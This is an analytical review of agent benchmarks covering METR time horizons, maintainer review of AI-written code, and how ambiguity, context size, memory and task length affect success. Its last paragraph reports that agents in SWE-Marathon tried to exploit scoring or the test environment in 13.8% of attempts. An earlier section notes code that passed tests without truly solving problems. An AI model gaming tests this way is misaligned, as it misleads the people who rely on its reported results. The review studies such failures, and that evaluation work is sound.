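The transcripts of agents' runs give some idea of which factors matter. Kwa and colleagues found that agents had trouble judging whether a solution was correct when they had no tests or other easy way to check it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length combine limited feedback with a scarce resource: the agent must work out a hidden function, and each probe of it uses up some of that resource.

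Agents also often failed to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that explained how to use a programming interface. Even the agents that eventually succeeded typically began by guessing the commands and read the file only after an error. In another task, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and the reviewers never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies a file's encoding.

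Newer models were better at recovering from visible errors. Of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 ended with it repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two of 32 failed runs by o1. But half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting work without checking it properly, up from about a quarter for GPT-4. o1's failures were on harder tasks, so this doesn't show that it was more careless. It does suggest that noticing hidden errors is a separate skill from fixing visible ones, and that messy work needs more of that skill.

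These observations are more useful as an explanation of the regression than as independent confirmation of it, since METR chose the factors partly from its impressions of where agents struggled. An agent can learn from an error message that something is wrong, but if it writes a research paper with a flawed argument, it may get no warning until a reviewer reads it.

### Messier tasks in the November 2026 update

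Some of METR's newer tasks are much harder to check. For the update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents still made progress on evaluation design. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Agents are therefore improving at some messy work, but we can't tell whether they are improving as fast as on METR's other tasks, because two ratings on a verbal scale don't give a doubling time.

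Slow or unclear feedback could also affect the trend through training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. A model can make thousands of attempts at a coding problem in the time it takes to learn whether one research direction was a good idea.

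Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check the answers. It cautions that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up similarly. Kwa and colleagues' comparison ends in May 2025, so it could have missed most of any divergence between the two kinds of task.

In Filan's interview, David Rein accepted a similar concern, that METR's choice of fields could overstate what agents can do elsewhere because developers concentrate on those fields. But he thought that if the training methods are general, developers may find it relatively easy to apply them to other work. In that case, performance on messy tasks would lag for a while and then catch up. The improvement in evaluation design is compatible with this, but also with a gap that keeps growing.

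The 2025 messiness scores don't cover the long tasks that METR (2026) added in January or the more open-ended ones in the November update. Scoring the current tasks on each messiness factor separately would show whether any of them are as messy as real projects. To compare growth rates, METR would also need to run older models on the messiest tasks, and many of those models might score zero. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

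## What changes when people judge the work instead of automatic tests?

One of the 16 messiness factors is that scoring needs human judgement. No task in METR's 2025 suite has that factor, but most paid work does. An automatic test runs the submitted code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A colleague reviewing the same code may send it back even if it passes every test, because the documentation is incomplete, the author wrote too few new tests, or the style doesn't fit the rest of the project.

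Scoring is therefore one of the hidden facets in METR's data. Human reviewers might be stricter than automatic tests by the same amount for every agent, or by more for some agents than for others, and we can't tell which from automatic scores.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. Finding out which error is larger requires scoring the same work both with tests and by human judgment, which METR has done twice.

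### Eighteen issues from two projects

The first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent worked in a copy of the repository but couldn't see the tests that the human developer had written for the issue.

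The agent's code passed all of the automatic tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's researchers then reviewed one solution to each of 15 issues. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Share of the 4 that passed | Share of the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 100% | 91% |
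| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

Apart from failures in the core function, problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. Four solutions is a very small sample, but these results show no sign that passing the tests predicts anything a reviewer cares about beyond the core function.

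To resolve one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. Its main code did the same job as the human version but was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and didn't use the project's existing function for counting characters. The agent also didn't write adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the work.

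METR counted a solution as mergeable only if it had none of the five problems. Each of the 15 solutions had at least three of them, so all would still have failed under a looser standard that ignored any two.

The agents' work looks better when measured by how long it would take to repair. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code. An agent that leaves 26 minutes of work on a 78-minute task might well be useful, but its attempt would count as a failure in a time horizon, which includes only finished tasks as successes.

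Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, so the horizon formula predicts 44% success on tasks of 1.3 hours, compared with the actual pass rate of 38%. But 1.3 hours is how long the tasks take insiders. If outsiders needed 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's experiment on its own pull requests, the formula would predict only 6% to 17%. The agent did better than that, which fits the earlier evidence that the context ratio falls as tasks get longer. It also helped that both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public. Knowing the project may have mattered more for making the code acceptable than for making it work.

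The study is too small to estimate rates precisely. With no successes in 15 reviews, the true share of mergeable solutions could still be around 20%. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, a forum copy of the post, also advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and require more documentation and testing than most software. METR also used a basic agent, and better software or project-specific examples might have improved the results.

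### Maintainers review code that passed its tests

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), replaced METR's own reviewers with people who maintain the projects. Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real open-source issues. The solutions came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

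Of the 296 solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see how often the tests reject good work, and found that this happened on one issue out of 27. Overly strict tests therefore seem to be a minor problem in this benchmark, whose creators had screened out unfair tests. For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests.

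METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the solutions but not which ones. They saw each issue at most once per round and did not become stricter or more lenient in later rounds. The blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a merged solution or recognise an AI's style.

Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from their code and asked the maintainers not to penalise missing tests, the most common fault among passing solutions in the first study. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them the code had passed a set of tests.

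The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions. METR's figures imply that they accepted about 38% of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Across all attempts, agents passed the tests about 56% of the time, and passed both the tests and the maintainers' review about 21% of the time.

Maintainers accepted 68% of human code, so METR divides acceptance rates by 68% to adjust for their strictness. This narrows the average gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests. The gap appears in all three projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

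Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the code didn't fix the issue, it broke something else, or its quality was too low. All three occurred, so the tests missed real bugs as well as style problems. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more code accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more code that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, most of the change was from code that failed the tests to code that worked but was of poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

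### Horizons based on acceptance

METR also calculated time horizons from both kinds of score, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each fix takes a person.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
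| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

The ratios are rough because the minutes are rounded and because most SWE-bench fixes take people a similar time, so METR has to extrapolate. But the formula that converts success rates to horizons gives a similar answer. A fall from 56% to 21% is a drop of about 1.56 in log-odds, which, with a slope of 0.86, divides the horizon by about six.

Part of that reduction arises because maintainers would also have rejected a third of the human code. With METR's adjustment for this, the fall is from 56% to about 32%, and the horizon shrinks only about threefold. The threefold figure is better for comparing agents with people, while the sixfold figure is more relevant for predicting whether a particular maintainer will accept an agent's code as it stands.

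A single correction factor isn't enough because the gap between test-based and maintainer-based horizons differs by model. GPT-5 has the second-longest horizon of the five models when tests score the work, but it ties for the shortest when maintainers do. In G theory, this is an agent × scoring interaction.

The effect on growth is much less clear. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, the estimated doubling time was about ten months longer under maintainer review, but the 95% interval runs from two months shorter to 158 months longer. METR drew no conclusion about the trend from this.

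Dividing the horizons of late 2026 by three or six would also be wrong, because the newest model in the study is more than a year old and code quality was already changing quickly between models. Most tasks in METR's suite don't require code to fit into an existing project. The correction applies when someone uses a horizon to predict how agents will do on work that colleagues must accept.

### Judgement tasks in the November 2026 update

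The update by Kinniment and colleagues has two judgement tasks, evaluation design and the scoring of philosophical arguments. Human judgement is the only standard for these tasks, whereas code can also be checked with tests.

Newsroom America reports that the models produced no useful evaluation designs, but also that newer models were "borderline above the bar". Both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a design might be coherent enough to run but measure nothing that METR wants to know. METR's own researchers judged the designs and were also their intended users. Most workplaces judge work this way, but another organisation might have picked different winners.

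METR (2026) had seen a similar contrast in June, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model succeeded at some hard software tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. But on an open-ended research task, it showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

In the philosophy task, the model is the judge. The task probably uses *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) listed in September among its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its point is to the text, how strong the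 attack is and whether its claims are correct, and also gave it an overall score. Rating a short text and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 missed this and gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

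*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a scoring formula for such errors, in which 0 is perfect agreement with the human rater and 1 is the worst possible disagreement. The overall score has half the weight, and centrality multiplied by strength has a fifth. Opus 4's mistakes about strength and correctness alone would add 0.28 to the total.

The human standard is largely one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while the next most active of the six raters rated 211. Any taste peculiar to Cooper would therefore count as the right answer, which is the same problem as a facet with only one condition. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge some subjectivity. When raters differed widely, they discussed the case and sometimes added a revised score.

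Another weakness of the dataset favours the models. Most of its model-written critiques are weak and most of the researchers' long critiques are strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the writing style. If METR's task has the same weakness, the models' failure to match people is a worse result than it looks.

### First drafts against finished work

The human code in the maintainer study had an advantage. The 47 human solutions were the versions that projects had finally merged, and developers usually revise a pull request after a colleague comments on it. The agents got one attempt and no comments, so METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. A fairer comparison would use people's first drafts or let the agents revise.

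The short repair times in the 2025 study suggest that one round of comments could fix many solutions. But a test that allowed comments would measure the agent and reviewer together, and would have to count the reviewer's time. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished solution, including review and revision.

### How much do reviewers disagree?

The maintainers rejected about one in three solutions that their own projects had once merged, so their decisions are clearly noisy. METR can't say how often two maintainers would agree on the same code, because it split scikit-learn's solutions between that project's two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones.

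Much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. On average, maintainers judged the human solutions to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated 85% of those solutions as at least 80% of the way there. A yes-or-no decision exaggerates small differences, because two reviewers with nearly the same opinion can make opposite decisions. In the pull-request experiment, where METR's own maintainers could give partial credit, they agreed closely.

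METR repeated its analysis with a lower bar of 80% progress. The agents' adjusted scores were still about half their automatic test scores, so strictness about final details can't explain the gap.

Noise in maintainers' decisions could also make the gap look too small. Dividing by 68% is valid only if maintainers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. In that case, about 56% of the AI solutions that passed the tests were truly mergeable. If maintainers also accepted one in ten bad solutions, the figure would fall to 48%.

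People can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. For example, four raters in Cooper and colleagues' dataset scored the same critique of an argument for approval voting between 0.55 and 0.94 for strength, but between 0.27 and 0.35 overall. The maintainers' verdicts may likewise be more reliable than the reasons they chose, particularly where a solution had several faults and METR asked for the main one.

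### Can instructions state the missing standards?

METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. An agent can't be expected to meet a requirement it has no way of knowing about, and a sentence such as "add documentation in the project's usual format" is easy to write.

In the 2025 study's small sample, stating a standard in the prompt didn't reliably lead Claude 3.7 Sonnet to meet it. The prompt told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, but 11 of the 15 solutions still had formatting or typing errors. The prompt didn't ask for documentation of the new code, and 11 of the 13 solutions that needed it had inadequate documentation. Newer models may follow stated standards much better.

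In the experiments with context files, written guidance about a project barely raised success rates. Those results don't settle the matter either, because the experiments measured only whether the code worked. A file that taught an agent the project's style and documentation rules could have made its code much more acceptable to a maintainer without changing the success rate.

Training could also narrow the gap. METR suggests that language models might act as judges during training and reward qualities that tests don't measure. This would work only to the extent that the models' judgments match those of the people who have to accept the work, and Anand's results show that current judges differ considerably even from one another.

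## What happens when repository size, ambiguity and memory demands are varied?

Unlike METR's self-contained tasks, work on a real project may require an agent to work in a large codebase, interpret a request that leaves out important details, or recall something it learned weeks ago. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 each increase one of these demands and measure how much agents' success falls.

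Ideally, the same agents would attempt the same tasks twice, with only one demand changed. This is hard to arrange because the demands tend to increase together. Larger projects often need larger changes, for example, which take people longer. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so a drop in success may be no bigger than the horizon formula would predict from the extra length.

### The same task with more to read

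*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) comes closest to this ideal. It has 15 office tasks, such as finding final exams in course announcements and emails and listing them in a spreadsheet. The instructions, tools and scoring rules stay the same, while a program adds more courses, announcements and emails for the agent to search. The amount of material ranges from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each model made 75 attempts at each size.

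| Model | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 65% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 52% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 36% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 45% | 11% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 75% | 25% | 8% | 3% |

Every model did much worse with more material, but some declined faster than others. Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 24 percentage points at the smallest size and trailed it at the two largest. In G theory, this is an agent × condition interaction, like the one between agents and scoring methods.

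Some of the difference probably comes from each model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. "Context" here doesn't mean knowledge of a project. The window was 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 400,000 for GPT-5.2, and an agent that went over its limit lost the oldest text. But a large window isn't enough on its own, since Gemini 3 Flash could take in more than a million tokens and still did worse than GPT-5.2 at every size.

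Agents with more material often stopped looking too early. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most of them made few additional searches even though there was more to find. One agent had to list all the products in a store that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no matches and stopped. Agents also corrupted facts they had already found. One correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

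Better agent software can recover some of the loss. Zeng and colleagues let models write short programs that go through the data and return only the result, so the models have less to read. With 128,000 tokens of material, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 39% to 49% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 11% to 24%. Anthropic's version of the technique raised Opus 4.5's from 34% to 49%. However, running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's full agent software lowered its success rate to 27%, partly because it started many helper agents without giving them the tools they needed. The researchers tested only at 128,000 tokens, so it isn't clear whether these techniques reduce the penalty for extra material or would help just as much with less material.

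### Vague instructions, with and without questions

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of ambiguity on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue to remove most of the detail. Agents then got the full issue, the vague one, or the vague one with the chance to question a simulated user who had read the full version. The code and the automatic tests were the same in all three conditions.

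The success rates in the table are approximate. For vague issues with questions, each rate is the average of two published rates, one for issues where the agent learned where the files to change were and one for issues where it didn't. The rates for full issues are calculated from the share of full performance that each model recovered by asking questions. The rates for vague issues without questions are ranges, based on the finding that questions raised success by at most 74% in relative terms.

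| Model | Full issue | Vague issue | Vague issue with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 35–62% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 50% | 23–40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 12% | 4–7% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9% | 3–5% | 5% |

Questions helped every model by a statistically significant amount, but none of them did as well as with the full issue.

The middle column does not fairly compare agents with people, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues count an issue as underspecified if it lacks information an expert would need to solve it. A person given only the vague version would often fail too, or would ask someone. The loss that remains after the agent has asked its questions is more relevant to real work.

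That loss can be converted into a reduction in time horizon, because SWE-bench Verified has estimates of how long its issues take people. A slope of 0.86 also gave roughly the right answer for this benchmark in METR's maintainer study. At that slope, Sonnet 4's fall from 69% to 62% shortens its horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Without questions, the factor is between 1.5 and 5.

In practice, the loss could be larger. The researchers required the agents to ask questions, because by default the models went ahead without asking. When the models had to decide for themselves whether an issue was too vague, only the two versions of Claude Sonnet did this well (89% and 84% accuracy). The simulated user was also unusually helpful, because it answered immediately and had information on which files needed changing. A real colleague might be away or might not have decided what they want.

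Agents also don't always use the answers they get. Qwen 3 Coder, an open model, sometimes asked where the relevant files were and then searched the whole codebase for them anyway. It solved 52% of the issues where it got this information and 55% of the others.

GPT-4o removed more detail from the issues than people usually leave out, since real vague issues more often include error messages and bits of code. This makes vagueness look more harmful than it usually is. But the issues come from well-known projects, and some models seem to have filled the gaps from memory, which they couldn't do in a company's private codebase. This makes vagueness look less harmful than it would be there.

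*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) reports a larger effect. The benchmark gives agents a problem description, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions to write. Without the requirements and function names, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

Part of that drop is an artifact of the scoring. In one problem, the agent has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalog, and the requirements specify a function called "stage_from_google_books". If the tests look for that name, an agent that hasn't seen it could write working code and still fail. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, and their result can't show how much of the drop comes from real misunderstanding.

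An agent could avoid many wrong guesses by asking a good question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of information raise success on software tasks and uses the results to train models to ask better questions. If this works well, the loss from vague instructions could shrink even if models don't get better at programming.

### A long history of unrelated work

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between long tasks, long inputs and memory, which researchers often treat as one problem. Task length is the number of steps a task requires, and memory is whether information from one step or session is still available later. Both are separate from the size of the context window. A task can have many steps but need little memory, and an agent with a huge context window can still start every session without any information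 from the last one.

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could use information from earlier in a long history. An agent first did half of a web task, such as finding hotels near an airport. The researchers then added records of unrelated tasks to its history, as if the user had asked for other things in the meantime. Finally, they asked for the second half in words that referred back to the first, such as restaurants near "that airport". They used 56 tasks and histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

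Without the unrelated records, the agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time. With 150,000 tokens of history, the success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 46.2% to 21.2% for o4-mini. The paper's summary describes a drop to below 10%, which is true of GPT-4.1 but not o4-mini. OpenAI released both models in April 2025, but o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it acts.

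Besides adding history, the researchers moved the agent's browser to the last unrelated website, so the agent had to remember which site to return to. Across all history lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to get back to the right site in 72% of attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 48%. Often the agent continued the most recent unrelated task. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right site, it completed the task 48% of the time, about as often as agents did without the extra history. Most of its drop in performance therefore came from failing to remember or follow the current request, while its ability to use websites was largely intact.

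Chung and colleagues found that having the agent summarize the relevant parts of its history before each step helped modestly. Many real agents start each task with an empty history and look things up when needed, which would avoid the distraction but could lose the information the user is referring to.

*AgentLongBench* (2026) found that agents had trouble keeping track of facts that changed over many steps. They also did worse when they had to find the answer in dense output from software tools, even when the total amount of text was the same.

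### Adding steps to a task

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, varied the number of steps in tasks using a benchmark called HORIZON. They lengthened tasks by adding steps the agent couldn't skip or by joining several short tasks together. For one combined web task, the agent had to find out what customers think of a brush and how much the user's latest cancelled and latest pending orders cost. They collected more than 3,100 attempts at over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, and plotted success against task length for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

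Success fell sharply in all four areas, but at different lengths. Web agents failed after very few additions, while operating-system and database agents kept working through more of them. In the robot tasks, the GPT-5 agent's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as length increased. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

Either the later parts of these tasks must have been harder than the first, or mistakes in one part must have spoiled the next, because small independent errors would not add up quickly enough to explain a 7% success rate. If every part had a 93% chance of success and the parts were independent, two parts would succeed together 86% of the time, and success would fall to 7% only after about 34 parts. These tasks involve moving three cubes with four basic actions.

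The robot tasks are an extreme case because the agent writes its whole plan before the robot moves. It can't see that a cube has slipped and try again, whereas a coding agent can run its code and fix the errors. METR's slope doesn't apply here either. At a slope of 0.86, the success rate would fall from 93% to 7% only if the task took people about 350 times as long, and moving a few more cubes doesn't add that much time.

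The selection of tasks also exaggerates the drop in two of the other areas. Wang and colleagues began with website and operating system tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so its success rate would have fallen somewhat on a second try even without extra steps.

The researchers had a language model label the failed attempts by cause. They report that planning errors and memory failures become more important as tasks get longer. In one example, a shopping agent is told to buy only new items and applies the right filter. After a long search, it adds a refurbished item to the cart, even though the instruction is still in its context window.

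The labels are reasonably reliable but not precise. On 40 failed attempts, agreement between the language model and one expert was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement between two experts was only 0.61. Wang and colleagues conclude that better models alone probably won't solve these problems and that agents need better planning and memory software. Their experiment can't really show this, because it doesn't compare older and newer models from the same developer.

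Some independent evidence suggests that early mistakes matter. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the earliest error that led to the failure occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A longer task gives an agent more chances to notice such an error, but also more time to build on it. The study includes only failures, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

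### A large codebase or a large change?

Coding benchmarks for large projects tend to combine how much code there is with how much of it the agent must change. A one-line fix in a million-line codebase may be easy if the agent can search for the right file, while a change to 20 files may be hard even in a small project.

*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied project size most directly. It tested six models on 8,000 tasks in 1,000 projects of 2,000 to 41,000 lines. Average "comprehension" scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 from the easiest level to the hardest, and some models improved slightly. The researchers conclude that agents handle large projects very well.

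Their scores don't support that conclusion, because they don't measure whether the agent solved the task. One of the five comprehension measures, the execution success rate, multiplies the share of available tools that the agent used by the share of its tool calls that ran without errors. An agent that used all eight tools without errors would get a perfect score even if it fixed nothing. The other measures cover things such as consistent naming and readable code, which may have little to do with project size.

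The projects are also artificial and come from *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where software generated them from written specifications. A generated project may be tidier than one that many people have changed over ten years, and it has no history of decisions that an agent could overlook.

SWE-Bench Pro uses real projects and provides better evidence on how the size of a change affects success. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 codebases, and the human solutions change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. Success fell sharply as the number of files rose. On problems involving more than ten files, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded more than 10% of the time, while open models solved almost none. There were only 20 to 30 such problems.

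These are different problems, so those that require changes to more files may also be harder in other ways. Results also varied by codebase, with every model solving fewer than 10% of the problems in some and certain models solving more than half in others. Deng and colleagues suggest that complexity, documentation and the type of problem may all contribute, but they didn't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of size.

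They also tested agents on problems from 18 private startup codebases, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of those problems, compared with 41.8% of the public ones in the main results. But when runs on the public problems were limited to 50 steps and $2 per problem, GPT-5 solved only 25.9%. If the private runs had the same limits, the gap between public and private problems is about 10 percentage points instead of 26. Such limits can affect scores more than the choice of codebase does. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public problems in the main results but 17.6% in the limited runs.

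*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to varying only the size of the change. Its codebases come from SWE-bench and a related dataset, but the agent must make all the changes between one release of the software and the next, instead of fixing one issue. The 48 tasks require changing an average of 611 lines in 21 files, in codebases that average 78,000 lines. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of the release tasks.

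Since the codebases are similar, most of this drop must come from the larger changes. Le and colleagues interpret it as a weakness in sustained reasoning across many files. It could also arise simply because a release combines many separate pull requests and the agent passes only if all the tests pass. An agent that solves 73% of single issues would solve all five in a set of independent issues only about 20% of the time. The tasks that no agent solved averaged 15 pull requests, while the easiest group averaged fewer than two.

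Vague instructions seem to matter less here. By default, agents got the release notes and the text of any linked discussions, and removing the discussions lowered success only modestly.

The choice of agent software made a large difference for some models. GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, solved 39.6% of the release tasks with one kind of software and 4.2% with another. The pairing of model and software had a far smaller effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The paper's summary gives GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but its results table includes GLM-4.7's higher score.

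Larger changes therefore lower success rates, but the effect of a large codebase on its own remains unknown. The office tasks can't show this effect, because an agent that must list every exam has to read more when there are more announcements, while an agent fixing a bug can ignore most of the code. A better test would use the same bug and the same fix in a full codebase and in a copy with the unrelated parts removed.

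### What the missing human times prevent

The experiments differ in how well they isolate a single demand. The table begins with the best controlled.

| Source | Demand varied | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Material to search | People may need longer too |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Detail in the instructions | Some tasks become impossible without questions |
| Chung and colleagues | Unrelated history | The agent starts on the wrong website |
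| Wang and colleagues | Number of steps | The starting tasks are ones an agent had already solved |
| Le and colleagues | Size of the change | The tasks, instructions and number of tests |
| Deng and colleagues | Files to change | The problems and often the codebases |
| Qiu and colleagues | Size of the project | The projects and tasks, with no measure of success |

Only the issues used by Vijayvargiya and colleagues have estimated human times. Without human times, researchers can't estimate the slope of success against task length, so they can't convert a drop in success into a shorter horizon. They also can't tell whether agents did worse than they would on any task of the same length.

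The release tasks illustrate the second problem. GPT-5.2 scores 72.8% on the single issues and 22.9% on the release tasks, a drop of 2.20 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.86, the horizon formula predicts this drop if the release tasks take people about 13 times as long as the single issues. That is plausible, because nearly a third of the single issues need changes to only one or two lines. In that case, GPT-5.2 could have the same horizon on both benchmarks, and the drop would not be evidence that horizons fail to generalize.

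The same problem affects the office tasks, where the material grows 32-fold. If human time also grew 32-fold, the formula would predict a drop of 2.98 in log-odds. GPT-5.2 dropped by 2.25 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.94, so GPT-5.2 would have done better than predicted on the longer tasks and Opus 4.5 worse. But if a person could find everything with a few searches, human time would barely change, and both models would have much shorter horizons with more material. Timing a few people on each of the 15 tasks at the smallest and largest sizes would largely settle how much human time grows.

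### Do newer models lose less?

Log-odds are again a better measure than percentage points, because a model that solves only 20% of the easier tasks can't lose 50 points on the harder ones. The table compares OpenAI models on the single issues and the release tasks. All the release results use the same agent software.

| Model | Single issues | Release tasks | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
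| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 21.6% | 6.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.6% | 10.4% | 1.7 |
| o3 | 58.4% | 6.3% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 20.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 22.9% | 2.2 |

Newer models solved more of both kinds of task, but their drop in log-odds didn't shrink. With only 48 release tasks, each drop has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 to 1.2, so a moderate change in either direction would be hard to detect. Models may also have seen solutions to the single issues in training, which would raise their scores on those issues and make the drop look larger. Chen, Wang and Qu list such leaks among the known weaknesses of SWE-bench results.

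The results for vague instructions look similar. With questions allowed, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its performance on full issues and Sonnet 4 reached 89%. The gap is smaller in log-odds, where the remaining losses are about 0.40 and 0.34. These losses would divide the models' horizons by 1.6 and 1.5, which is practically the same. Sonnet 4 also had up to 100 steps per issue, while Sonnet 3.5 had 30, so even this small difference may not come from the model.

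For long histories and large amounts of material, the differences between models of about the same age are larger than any trend over time these experiments could show. A long history reduced GPT-4.1's log-odds nearly three times as much as o4-mini's. The memory penalty could therefore appear to shrink or grow over time depending on which two models are compared.

These experiments don't include the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. *SWE-Marathon* (June 2026) provides the most recent evidence on very large software tasks. Agents process an average of 27 million tokens per attempt on its 20 tasks, and the leading agents of the time solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, an agent tried to exploit the scoring or the test environment instead of doing the work. Size, memory and planning demands all increase together in these tasks, so we can't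 tell from the low scores which of them caused the failures.

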